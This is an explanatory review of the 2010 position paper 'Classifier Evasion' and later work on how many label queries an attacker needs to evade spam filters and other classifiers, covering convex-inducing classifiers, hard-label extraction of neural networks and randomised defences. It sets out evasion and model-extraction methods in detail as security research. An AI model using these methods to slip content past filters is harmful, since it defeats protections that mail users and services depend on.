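# "Classifier Evasion: Models and Open Problems" (Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang, Joseph and Tygar, 2010) and how its ten questions were answered

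## What problem did the paper pose, and what was known in 2010?

Classifier evasion means altering an input that an automatic filter would block until the filter lets it through. Spam filters, intrusion detectors and fraud detectors all rely on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into those to flag and those to pass, and each has people who want to get past it. *Classifier Evasion* uses the example of a spammer whose message would be flagged by a public webmail service. The spammer opens a dummy account on the service, sends variants of the message to it, and sees which ones the filter passes. Every edit makes the message a little less useful, so the spammer wants the smallest edit that works. The spammer also wants to run few tests, because a long run of near-identical messages takes resources and arouses suspicion. The problem is to determine how many tests the spammer needs.

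Blaine Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein, Ling Huang, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar wrote *Classifier Evasion* for a 2010 workshop on privacy and security issues in data mining and machine learning, and Springer published it in the proceedings a year later. It is a position paper with no new theorems, and it mainly states the problem and poses ten open questions about it.

### The formal problem

An instance is one input to the classifier, written as a point x with D numerical features. For an email, these might be the counts of D different words. The classifier f assigns each point to either the positive class ('+'), which it flags, or the negative class ('−'), which it lets through. The attacker can submit any point but sees only the label f assigns to it. Each submission is called a membership query.

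The target instance, x^A, is the flagged instance that the attacker would most like to send unchanged. An adversarial cost A(x) measures how far another instance x is from it. This literature mostly uses two distances. The ℓ1 cost adds up the changes to each feature, often with a weight on each. It suits email editing, where deleting the link to the shop hurts the attacker more than deleting an ordinary word. The ℓ2 cost is the straight-line distance.

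The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the greatest lower bound on the cost of any instance that gets through:

MAC(f, A) = inf { A(x) : f(x) = '−' }

An attacker who can only query the classifier for labels will rarely find an instance whose cost is exactly the MAC, so the attack succeeds if it finds an ε-IMAC. This is an instance in the negative class whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times the MAC. With ε = 0.1, the cost is at most ten per cent above the MAC.

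One more quantity is necessary before "few queries" has a meaning. Suppose the attacker starts out knowing that the MAC lies between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. Along a single line, a binary search narrows the ratio b/a to 1 + ε in

L = ⌈ log₂( log₂(b/a) / log₂(1 + ε) ) ⌉

steps. This definition comes from a longer companion paper, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*; in the workshop paper L shrinks to log(1/ε). A family of classifiers is ε-IMAC searchable, under a given family of cost functions, if an algorithm can find an ε-IMAC for every classifier and every cost function in those families with a number of queries polynomial in D and L. The count is the query complexity: queries in the worst case, with computing time free of charge.

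The attacker in this model knows a good deal. They know the family that the classifier belongs to, though not which member it is. They know the features and can query any point in feature space, including points that correspond to no real email. They hold one instance of each class, x^A and some x⁻ that gets through. The classifier itself is deterministic and stays fixed during the attack. Nelson and colleagues grant all this on purpose, because they want to study a worst-case attacker. If even that attacker needs exponentially many queries, the defender has real evidence of security. (At the other extreme, if the family has a single member, the attacker can work everything out offline and needs no queries at all.)

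### From linear classifiers to convex-inducing ones

Lowd and Meek first posed the problem in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), calling it adversarial classifier reverse engineering. Earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues had computed the attacker's best move assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought this assumption unrealistic and let their attacker make membership queries instead.

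They solved the case of linear classifiers, which flag an instance when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time were linear. Their attacker starts with a flagged instance and changes its features one by one to match an instance that passes. The feature whose change flips the label must have a non-zero weight. The attacker treats that weight as 1 and adjusts the feature by binary search until the instance is just beside the boundary. Changing the feature by 1 then gives an instance at a known distance from the boundary. From there, the attacker changes each remaining feature separately until the label flips, and the size of the change gives that feature's weight relative to the first.

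Once the attacker has the weights, they change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, since changing any other feature would give less movement towards the boundary for the same cost. The procedure takes on the order of L·D queries. Lowd and Meek also treated yes-or-no features, where they could guarantee only a cost of at most twice the minimum.

This is evasion by reverse-engineering, which later papers call model extraction. The attacker first recovers the classifier, then calculates the low-cost instance from it. This approach does not scale to richer families such as the convex-inducing classifiers, because learning the boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries in D. A classifier is convex-inducing if its positive or negative class is convex, meaning that the class contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The family includes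 linear classifiers, anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal data, and classifiers whose positive class is an intersection of any number of half-spaces or balls.

In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that the attacker can skip reverse-engineering the classifier. After some number of queries, many classifiers still fit the answers, and they may disagree greatly in regions far from the target, but the attacker only needs one instance that is an ε-IMAC for all of them.

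### Convex positive class: checking the corners

This example uses the ℓ1 cost and assumes that the positive class is convex. All instances with cost at most C form a ball around the target x^A. The ball is a diamond in two dimensions and has 2D corners in D dimensions. Each corner differs from x^A in a single feature, moved up or down.

Every point of the ball is a weighted average of x^A and the corners. So if the classifier flags all 2D corners, it must also flag the entire ball, by convexity, and the MAC is at least C. If even one corner gets through, the attacker has an evading instance of cost C, and the MAC is at most C. 2D queries are therefore enough to tell which side of C the MAC is on.

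Multi-line search repeats this test in a binary search on C. Because the target accuracy is a ratio, each round tests the geometric mean of the current bounds, √(a·b).

With D = 100, starting bounds of 1 and 16, and ε = 0.1, the attacker first tests the 200 corners at cost 4. The next cost to try is 8 if the classifier flags them all, and 2 otherwise. The ratio between the bounds falls from 16 to 4, then 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09, which is below 1 + ε = 1.1. This takes L = 5 rounds of at most 200 queries each, or at most 1,000 in total. A real run would often need fewer, because the attacker ends a round at the first corner that gets through. The attacker can then drop every direction in which the classifier flagged the corner at that cost, since convexity guarantees that it also flags all lower-cost points in the same direction. The final instance differs from the target in only one feature.

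Nelson and colleagues also give a variant, K-step multi-line search, with a better worst case for large L. The attacker picks one direction and runs K = ⌈√L⌉ steps of binary search along it before testing the resulting lower bound in the other directions. If the classifier flags all of those corners, the gap has shrunk by K steps at the price of one sweep. If one gets through, the attacker can discard at least one direction for good. The bound is

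L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1)·2D

queries. In the example this comes to 5 + 7·200 = 1,405, which is worse than the 1,000 of the plain method. The variant pulls ahead only from about L = 8, where its bound is 1,408 against 1,600, and with the same starting bounds L reaches 8 only when ε drops to about two per cent. For an accuracy of one part in a million, L is 22 and the comparison is 2,222 against 4,400. The improvement is real, but it belongs mostly to the asymptotic theory.

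### Convex negative class: cutting down a hidden set

When the negative class is the convex one, the corner test fails, because the class can cross a face of the diamond without touching any corner. For this case Nelson and colleagues use a randomised ellipsoid method from Bertsimas and Vempala. For a given cost C, the attacker draws random points from the negative class by a random walk, using membership queries to stay inside it. If one of the points costs at most C, the attacker has a new upper bound. If none does, the attacker averages half the sample to estimate the centre of the set, cuts the set through that centre, and keeps the side that contains the cost ball, whose shape the attacker knows. With high probability each cut leaves at most two-thirds of the volume. The search takes about D cuts, each cut needs about D samples, and each sample needs about D³ steps of the walk, so the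 total is about D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but for D = 100 it means ten billion queries, which is hardly practical. An attacker who doesn't know which class is convex can run both searches.

### The cost function changes the answer

The ellipsoid method works for ℓ2 as well as ℓ1, but the corner method fails for ℓ2 because an ℓ2 ball has no corners. To certify that the classifier flags the whole ball, the attacker must find flagged points whose convex hull contains it, which is very hard in high dimensions.

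Nelson and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Suppose the classifier flags everything closer than b to the target. Project each flagged query outwards onto the sphere of radius b. If these projections leave a large enough patch of the sphere uncovered, a second classifier with a convex positive class fits all the same answers but lets through a much cheaper instance in the middle of the patch. No instance is then an ε-IMAC for both classifiers. The attacker must therefore cover the sphere with caps whose half-angle has cosine 1/(1 + ε), about 25 degrees for ε = 0.1. This takes at least

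( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D−2)/2)

queries. For D = 100 and ε = 0.1 the number is about 1.9 × 10³⁷, where the ℓ1 attacker needed a thousand.

Raising the tolerance ε reduces the bound only slowly. At ε = 1, where the attacker accepts twice the minimal cost, the bound is still above a million. The 200 axis directions suffice again only when ε exceeds √D − 1, which is 9 in this example, and the attacker's cost may then be ten times the minimum. Whether a family of classifiers is hard or easy to evade therefore depends on the cost function. Convex-inducing classifiers are searchable under ℓ1 for every ε, but not under ℓ2 for any fixed ε.

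### Question 1: matching bounds and a deterministic method

In the first of the ten questions, Nelson and colleagues ask for matching upper and lower bounds and for a deterministic polynomial strategy that works on all convex-inducing classifiers. The ℓ2 bound rules out such a strategy for ℓ2 costs, so the open case is ℓ1.

For a convex positive class, K-step search gives an upper bound of O(L + √L·D). The lower bound is Ω(L + D), meaning that every algorithm needs at least a constant times that many queries. (The workshop paper has O for both bounds, but the companion paper has the correct Ω for the lower one.) The lower bound includes D because, with too few queries for the number of dimensions, the flagged points all lie in a flat slice of the space, and a second, much thinner positive class fits the same answers. It includes L because each answer can at best halve the gap between the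 logarithms of the search's two bounds.

The upper bound O(L + √L·D) therefore exceeds the lower bound Ω(L + D) by a factor of at most about √L. This factor is small because L grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and it stays below five even when ε is one part in a million. In the worked example, the exact lower bound is 100 queries and the best upper bound is 1,000, but constants account for a good part of that difference. Multi-line search is also already deterministic. In 2010, better results were mainly needed for the other case, a convex negative class, where the only available method was randomised and took D⁵ queries.

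That side is a standard problem in another field, convex optimisation with a membership oracle, which means minimising a known convex cost over an unknown convex set using only membership queries. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) reduced the number of queries to about D², again up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm uses only about D membership queries to build a separating plane, which has the set on one side and a given outside point on the other. The algorithm starts from a random point near a known centre, measures how far the set extends in the direction of the outside point, and estimates how that distance changes as each coordinate of the starting point shifts slightly. A standard cutting-plane method needs about D such planes. For D = 100, the number of queries falls from ten billion to ten thousand, before constants and logarithms.

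The method carries over to evasion with small changes. Its output may lie just outside the set and its error guarantee is additive, but the attacker can fix both by adding only logarithmic factors to the complexity. A more serious condition is that the attacker must know the centre and radius of some ball inside the negative class. The first paper by Nelson and colleagues satisfies this condition by assuming that such a ball surrounds x⁻, but their companion paper assumes only that one exists somewhere, which is not enough.

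Under the same condition, a deterministic method was already known when the paper asked for one. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver gave deterministic polynomial reductions from optimisation to membership in a 1988 book, but these are too slow to be practical. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reduction takes at least D¹⁰ membership calls, or 10²⁰ for D = 100. Their own method is faster but depends on random sampling.

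There was no matching lower bound until Vempala (2026) proved, in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies*, that maximising a linear function over an unknown convex set takes on the order of D²/log² D membership queries, even for randomised algorithms. The hard cases are pairs of long, thin, box-like bodies that differ only in their length along one hidden direction. A query can distinguish the two bodies only if it points almost exactly in that direction.

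Vempala does not discuss evasion, but a short construction turns the problem of maximising a linear function into an evasion problem. It places the target instance beyond the whole negative class in every coordinate and sets the ℓ1 weights equal to the absolute values of the function's coefficients. Inside the negative class, the cost is then linear and equals a constant minus the function, so finding the lowest-cost instance is the same as maximising the function. Because the target is so far away, an error of ten per cent of the cost would be much larger than the difference between the two bodies, and the argument holds only if ε shrinks roughly as 1/D. At that accuracy, the upper and lower bounds for a convex negative class agree up to logarithmic factors, but the construction proves nothing for a fixed ε such as 0.1.

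Another 2026 paper, Kerger's *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, studies a similar but distinct problem. It presents a near-quadratic lower bound for deterministic algorithms, with a proof that an AI model found and Kerger verified in the proof language Lean. In that problem, the algorithm knows the set and asks for exact values of an unknown function, whereas the evading attacker knows the cost function but not the set, and gets one bit per query.

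None of this affects the √L gap for a convex positive class. In that case the attacker minimises a cost over points outside a convex set, so convex optimisation does not apply.

The other nine questions go beyond this setting. Questions 2 to 5 concern the classifiers: whether any family larger than the convex-inducing classifiers is searchable, whether an attacker can exploit the structure of support vector machines (classifiers that are linear only after a transformation of the features), what shapes of non-convex class make the search hard, and for which classifiers reverse-engineering is as easy as evasion. Question 8 concerns randomised classifiers, which can label the same instance differently from one query to the next. The remaining four change what the attacker has to work with: samples from which to train a surrogate classifier and study it offline (Question 6), feedback richer than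 a label (Question 7), the need to turn a point in feature space back into an email (Question 9), and a classifier that retrains on the attacker's queries (Question 10).

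## Which non-convex classifiers can be evaded with few queries?

The efficient searches for convex-inducing classifiers all use convexity to rule out points the attacker has never tested. Without convexity, an attacker who gets a '+' at one point learns little about the points around it.

When a classifier is non-convex, a search can stop at a local minimum. An attacker who starts from an unflagged instance and keeps making small improvements may reach a point where every small change either raises the cost or gets the instance flagged. An unflagged instance with a much lower cost may lie on the other side of the target.

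Evasion is even harder when the negative class has several disconnected pieces because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, one of them could be arbitrarily close to the target. For example, with D = 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) instances that differ from the target by exactly 0.01 in every feature, up or down. Each has an ℓ1 cost of 1, and any two are at least 0.02 apart. Suppose the classifier flags everything below a cost of 10 except a tiny pocket around one of these instances. Each query can test at most one of these places, so the attacker may need about 10³⁰ queries to find the pocket, and until then their best instance has ten times the minimum cost. A thin corridor from the pocket to the rest of the negative class would make the class contiguous (a single connected piece), but the attacker would then have to find the corridor.

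Any family that contains all such classifiers is therefore not searchable. This leaves the question of which smaller families exclude them or have a structure that the attacker can exploit.

### Filters with yes-or-no features

In 2010, Nelson and colleagues listed one positive result outside the convex-inducing family, for linear classifiers on Boolean features, which record only whether something such as a word is present. The attacker cannot query points between two Boolean instances, so line searches don't work. Lowd and Meek's algorithm instead starts from a message that gets through and lists the changes that separate it from the target. It undoes any single change, or replaces any two changes with one other, if the message still gets through. It stops when neither move works.

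If every change has the same cost, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If some passing message had fewer than half as many, its most helpful change would help more than the final message's two least helpful changes combined, so a swap would still be possible.

The search can still stop too early. Suppose the message's spam score must fall by 10. The attacker is using three edits that lower it by 3.4 each, while the best solution is two other edits that lower it by 5 each. Dropping one of the three edits leaves a total reduction of 6.8, and replacing two of them with one of the better edits leaves 3.4 + 5 = 8.4. Neither is enough, so the search ends with 1.5 times the minimum number of edits.

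Lowd and Meek ran an optimised version against two linear spam filters, 1,000 times for each filter and word list, and the final cost was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. Against a naive Bayes filter with a list of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries. The attacker never found a word that changed the label in 16 per cent of the runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against the other filter, and these figures exclude those runs.

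The same paper has another positive result, which Nelson and colleagues do not mention. It applies to a filter that flags any message containing at least one forbidden combination of k words. The attacker can recover the filter exactly by testing every combination separately, which takes on the order of Dᵏ queries for D words. With 1,000 words and forbidden pairs, that is about half a million queries. The attacker must then find the smallest set of words to delete so that no forbidden pair remains. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard but needs no further queries.

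Combining linear classifiers makes the Boolean problem much harder. Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, proved that evading unions or intersections of linear classifiers can take exponentially many queries. An example from Lowd and Meek shows that two classifiers are enough to cause difficulty. A linear classifier on Boolean features can let through exactly one instance, because a plane can separate any one corner of a cube from the others. If a filter flags only the instances that two such classifiers both flag, it lets through two instances. An attacker who has the one that suits them less can find the better one only by guessing.

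With continuous features and an ℓ1 cost, the same filter would be easy to evade because its positive class is an intersection of two half-spaces, which is convex. Stevens and Lowd also found that evasion is easy with Boolean features if the component classifiers use disjoint sets of features. For example, if one classifier uses the subject line and the other uses the body, edits to the subject line don't change the second classifier's score, so the attacker can adapt the attack on a single linear classifier.

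### When copying is as easy as evading

Recovering the forbidden word pairs is evasion by reverse-engineering. In Question 5, Nelson and colleagues ask which classes of classifiers are as easy to reverse-engineer as to evade. They report that the two tasks have the same query complexity for linear classifiers, but that reverse-engineering is strictly harder for convex-inducing classifiers in general.

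A positive class shaped like a cube takes far fewer queries to evade than to identify exactly. In 100 dimensions, a cube has 200 faces but 2¹⁰⁰ corners. Multi-line search needs at most 200 queries per round, but an attacker who wants to identify the class exactly must check every corner, in case an undiscovered half-space has cut it off, as Goldberg and Kwek (2000) explain in *The Precision of Query Points as a Resource for Learning Convex Polytopes with Membership Queries*. Their algorithm identifies a convex polytope, a convex body with flat faces, using a number of queries polynomial in its numbers of faces and corners, provided the corners are easy to list. A simplex has only 101 of each in 100 dimensions. Polytopes with few faces and few corners therefore seem to be an intermediate class of the kind Nelson and colleagues wanted, at least if "as easy" means that evasion and identification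 both take polynomially many queries.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014) give a far more general answer in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. They prove that an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer any classifier from an efficiently learnable class. They call a class efficiently learnable if some algorithm can, for any distribution of data, come close to the best classifier in the class with a number of examples and a running time polynomial in 1/error.

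In the proof, the attacker collects instances labeled by the defender's classifier and runs the same learning algorithm on them. The defender's classifier belongs to the class and fits these labels perfectly, so the lowest achievable error is zero and the algorithm gets close to it. The proof doesn't require convexity. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that they have answered the question of which classifiers are easy to evade "for practical purposes".

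The theorem only bounds the average error over a distribution, but an ε-IMAC depends on the labels of particular points near the target. Suppose two words always occur together in real emails. A filter that gives the first word a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0 then scores every real email exactly as a filter that gives each a weight of 1. A copy trained on such emails can have either set of weights without making any errors on real emails. An attacker who relies on the wrong copy may delete a word that has no effect on the real filter's score.

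The theorem holds for any distribution, so an attacker who can submit arbitrary queries could instead train the copy on random variations of the target. That would solve the problem with the two words, but not the problem of the hidden pocket. If the pocket takes up one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the sampled region, a copy can miss it entirely and have an error of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To guarantee a smaller error, the attacker would need a number of examples polynomial in 2¹⁰⁰.

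Searching the copy for the evading instance with the lowest adversarial cost also tends to find the copy's mistakes, because an instance that evades only the copy can have a lower cost than any that evades the original classifier. Vorobeychik and Li tested their theorem on the Enron email collection with naive Bayes and support vector machines. The copies were good, especially for the support vector machines, but Vorobeychik and Li again measured average error. Their theorem solves a modified problem and leaves Question 2 open as Nelson and colleagues posed it.

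### Copying neural networks from their labels

An exact copy would avoid the problem of average error. Cryptographers have tried to obtain one for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the whole network is linear and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where a neuron switches.

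*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses these bends to recover the weights from labels alone. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels, then follows the boundary until it bends. After collecting many bends, the attacker groups them by neuron. The bends from one neuron determine the flat surface on which it switches, and therefore its weights up to a constant factor.

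To find the sign of that factor, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend. The neuron changes the inputs to later layers more on the side where it is active, so the next bend tends to come sooner there. The attacker decides the sign by a majority vote over many bends, then repeats the procedure for the next layer.

An earlier label-only attack took exponential time, and its inventors had demonstrated it only on networks with up to four neurons. Carlini and colleagues reported an attack that takes polynomial time and polynomially many queries, and tested it on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They took shortcuts in the test by computing the slope of the boundary from the network's weights instead of by queries, assuming that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and leaving out the running time for grouping the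 bends, which they estimated at weeks for a naive implementation.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, raised a more basic objection. The attack can find a neuron only if the neuron switches somewhere that the attacker looks. They trained networks with 20 layers on two standard image sets and found neurons that were almost always active, with a chance of switching off that shrank exponentially with depth. Finding a bend for such a neuron would then take exponentially many queries. The attacker cannot ignore it either, because its output affects everything in later layers. (A neuron that is always inactive does no harm, since it outputs zero.)

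Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy. A neuron that is active on almost all inputs acts as a linear function on them, so the attacker can recover its effect in combination with the weights of the next layer. The resulting copy is correct wherever the neuron is active. This may not be enough for an attacker looking for an ε-IMAC, because the evading instance with the lowest adversarial cost could lie where the neuron switches off.

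Two papers dealt with the practical obstacles. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a much faster way to group the bends. It took about a minute for 2,000 bends, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. They then recovered the early layers of a small network, except for the signs, from labels alone. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) found a way to determine the signs from the bends already collected, with no extra queries, and extracted whole networks. The table gives their results for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

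| Attack | Network | Part recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 64 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 64 neurons | first layer | 21 million |
| Chen and colleagues | same | second layer | 1.8 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | same | 26 of 64 neurons in the third layer | 4.9 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons | all neurons that are active on more than 1% of random inputs | 5.3 billion |
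| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | same | 106 billion |

The copies of whole networks gave the same label as the original on 98.5 and 99.9 per cent of random inputs. Carlini and colleagues also added a full label-only extraction to their paper, but Ito and colleagues note that its network is artificial, with weights chosen in a way that makes the signs much easier to find. So complete extraction of a trained network works for up to about a hundred neurons and takes billions of queries.

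The attack by Carlini and colleagues cannot work with polynomially many queries on every ReLU network. It is simple to build a network with two hidden layers and about 200 neurons that computes the classifier with the hidden pocket, for any of the pocket's 2¹⁰⁰ positions, so ReLU networks as a family are not searchable. Carlini and colleagues say that their attack can fail on networks built to resist it, but that this is unlikely with normally trained networks. A positive answer to Question 2 for neural networks would need a precise condition that trained networks satisfy and the pocket network does not.

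### Searching the copy offline

Where extraction succeeds, the attacker should in principle be able to evade the classifier without any more queries. An attacker with an exact copy can search it for the evading instance with the lowest adversarial cost, and the definition of searchability does not limit computing time. This is an inference, since the extraction papers do not discuss ε-IMACs.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), by Kantchelian and two of the 2010 paper's authors, Tygar and Joseph, shows what such a search involves. A tree ensemble adds up the scores of many decision trees, each of which compares one feature at a time with a threshold. These thresholds divide the feature space into boxes. The total score is constant within each box and jumps at the edges, so the attacker has no slope to follow.

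Kantchelian and co-authors turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes-or-no variables record the result of each comparison, and linear constraints keep these results consistent and require a total score that the classifier lets through. A standard solver finds the instance with the lowest cost. This can be slow for large ensembles, because small trees can encode the clauses of an arbitrary logical formula. They therefore also give a faster method that may miss the optimum. In a digit-recognition test, both boosted trees and random forests were very easy to evade. Their attacker has the model from the start, so the work covers only the offline half of the problem.

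### Attacks without a guarantee

Most label-only attacks on image classifiers improve one evading instance step by step, without building a copy of the classifier. A well-known example of these decision-based attacks is HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published in 2020. The attacker moves an evading instance towards the target by binary search until it is just on the passing side of the boundary. They then submit many slightly shifted versions of it and use the labels to estimate which direction leads most directly away from the boundary. After a step in that direction, another binary search usually ends closer to the target than before, and the attacker repeats the process. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than the earlier Boundary Attack to get equally close to the target.

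For the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 lower bound for convex-inducing classifiers is more than 10¹¹⁶⁷ queries. The two results are compatible because HopSkipJump finds an evading instance close to the original image but doesn't guarantee that its distance is near the minimum. Its convergence analysis only shows that the search approaches a point where small moves along the boundary no longer reduce the distance, which may be a local minimum. The lower bound is on the queries needed to rule out a closer instance elsewhere, in the worst case over a family of classifiers.

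Such bounds should give a defender limited comfort, because many attackers just need to get below some fixed acceptable adversarial cost. If a barely visible change gets an image through, the attacker has no reason to care whether a change half that size would also have worked. The number of queries such an attacker needs can be small even when the bound for ε-IMACs is enormous.

### What makes a shape hard, and the case of support vector machines

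In Question 4, Nelson and colleagues ask which features of a non-convex region make it hard to search. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gives the closest theoretical answer. It proves a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to do about as well as the best attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundaries, which is roughly the attacker's uncertainty about where the boundary lies. A label carries at most one bit, so an attacker who must learn a lot about the boundary needs many queries. The bound gives meaningful security guarantees for two classical learning algorithms on two synthetic tasks.

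Entropy, however, describes a whole distribution of possible boundaries, while Nelson and colleagues asked about the geometry of a region. Entropy can also greatly understate the number of queries needed. The hidden pocket's position has only 100 bits of entropy, but finding it takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ queries, because almost every answer is '+' and provides almost no information.

Question 3 concerns support vector machines with a known non-linear kernel. Such a classifier scores an instance by its similarity to certain training examples, called support vectors, and the kernel is the formula for that similarity. Nelson and colleagues suggest that when there are few support vectors, an attacker could find them and rebuild the classifier.

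Evading a classifier with a quadratic kernel in few queries looks feasible. With D = 100, the score is a quadratic polynomial with 5,151 coefficients, and each boundary point the attacker finds gives one linear equation in them, so about 5,150 well-placed points would be enough. But the attacker knows these points only approximately, and a proof would have to show that the errors do not prevent the search from finding an ε-IMAC. A Gaussian kernel is harder because a sum of enough narrow bumps can approximate almost any shape, including one with a hidden pocket, so a guarantee would probably need a limit on the number of support vectors. None of the results above provides a proof for either kernel. The missing theorem would bound the number of labels an attacker needs to find an ε-IMAC, given a specific kernel and a limited number of support vectors.

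## Does randomising the answers make evasion harder?

The searches described so far assume that the classifier always gives the same instance the same label. A binary search depends on this because it permanently discards part of the remaining range after each answer, so one wrong answer can make it discard the part that contains the boundary. In Question 8, Nelson and colleagues ask how hard near-optimal evasion becomes when the classifier is randomised.

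The intuition in 2010 was that randomness should help the defender, because a randomised classifier picks each label with a probability the attacker doesn't know. One query then doesn't show which side of the boundary a point is on, as it would with a deterministic classifier. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had recommended randomised classifiers as a defence for this reason, but nobody had proved that they take more queries to evade.

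Nelson and colleagues suggest studying two kinds of randomised classifier. One has a fuzzy boundary, meaning that it answers randomly within a band of fixed width around an ordinary boundary. The other uses a probability model, such as logistic regression or one Gaussian distribution per class, and answers '+' with the probability that the model assigns to the instance being positive.

### A minimal cost for random answers

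A randomised classifier has no fixed negative class, so the MAC needs a new definition. Nelson and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the cost, equal to a constant λ times a probability. In the authors' posted copy of the paper, the formula is

RMAC(f, A) = inf { A(x) + λ · P(f(x) = '−') }, over x in the negative class.

This cannot be what they meant. The attacker wants the answer '−', so the formula makes an instance worse the more reliably it gets through. It also takes the minimum over a negative class that a randomised classifier doesn't have. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis from the same year, lets x range over all instances but keeps the penalty on '−'. With any deterministic classifier, the target itself then gives the minimum, because its cost and its penalty are both zero. The explanation beside the formula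 makes sense only if the penalty falls on '+':

RMAC(f, A) = inf { A(x) + λ · P(f(x) = '+') }, over all x.

Here λ is the price the attacker puts on being flagged. If the classifier is deterministic, getting through costs at least the MAC and sending the target unchanged costs λ. The new definition therefore agrees with the old one as long as λ is at least the MAC, which is the condition that Nelson and colleagues state. (Their example of a sufficient value, λ = A(x^A) + 1, looks like another slip, since the target's own cost is zero. A(x⁻) + 1 would work.)

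Suppose the target is at 0 on a line, and the attacker wants to minimise the distance from it plus λ times the probability of '+'. That probability is 1 up to x = 4, then falls linearly to 0 at x = 6. With λ = 10, the total is 10 at the target, 14 at x = 4 and 6 at x = 6, so the best point is x = 6, where the classifier never flags the attacker. With λ = 1, the total is 1 at the target and 6 at x = 6, so the attacker should send the target unchanged and accept being flagged.

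The best point in this example is always one of those two. A smooth curve allows a compromise between distance and the chance of being flagged. If the probability of '+' is 1/(1 + e^(2(x−5))), as in logistic regression, and λ is 10, the best point is about x = 6.44. The classifier still flags that point about 5 per cent of the time, but moving further away wouldn't reduce the chance enough to justify the extra distance.

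### What noise costs the attacker

If the noise is fresh on every query, the attacker can submit the same instance many times and take the majority label. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to stray from the true probability, gives a sufficient number of repeats. For a label that appears with probability p and an error chance of at most η, it is

n = ln(2/η) / (2(p − ½)²).

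To identify the more common label with 99 per cent confidence, an attacker must repeat a query about 17 times if that label appears 90 per cent of the time (x = 4.2 on the line above), about 265 times if it appears 60 per cent of the time (x = 4.8), and about 26,500 times if it appears 51 per cent of the time (x = 4.98). The number quadruples each time the distance to the midpoint at x = 5 halves, and a binary search for the boundary moves towards that midpoint. A defender who watches the sequence of queries would also easily notice hundreds of identical ones.

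Noise that flips every label with the same probability hinders the attacker less, because the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label. In the earlier example with 100 features, multi-line search took at most 1,000 queries. If each majority vote has an error chance below one in 100,000, the chance of any mistake in the whole search stays below 1 per cent. This takes 39 repeats per query, or up to 39,000 queries in total, if the classifier flips 10 per cent of labels, and 611 repeats per query if it flips 40 per cent. The number of repeats per query grows only with the logarithm of the length of the search, so a searchable family remains searchable with high probability at any fixed flip rate below one half.

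Uniform flips also harm the defender. A spam filter that flips 10 per cent of its labels blocks a tenth of the legitimate mail it would have passed. It also lets through a tenth of the spam it would have blocked, so a spammer can send the original message ten times and expect one copy to arrive. A fuzzy band avoids most of these errors by keeping the noise close to the boundary.

Inside such a band, randomness raises the query complexity, at least when the attacker wants high accuracy. The line example with λ = 10 shows this. Suppose an instance counts as a success if its total is at most (1 + ε) times the RMAC, and a second classifier has its band 8ε further out than the original. For small ε, no instance is a success for both classifiers. Their probabilities of '+' differ by at most 4ε at any point, so each query does little to tell them apart. An attacker who wants to succeed at least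 two-thirds of the time, whichever classifier it faces, therefore needs at least 1/(12ε) queries.

For an accuracy of one part in a million, this bound is more than 83,000 queries, while a binary search on a deterministic boundary takes 22. The bound grows with 1/ε rather than log(1/ε), so this family does not meet the 2010 definition of searchability. At ε = 0.1 the bound is less than one query, so it offers no protection.

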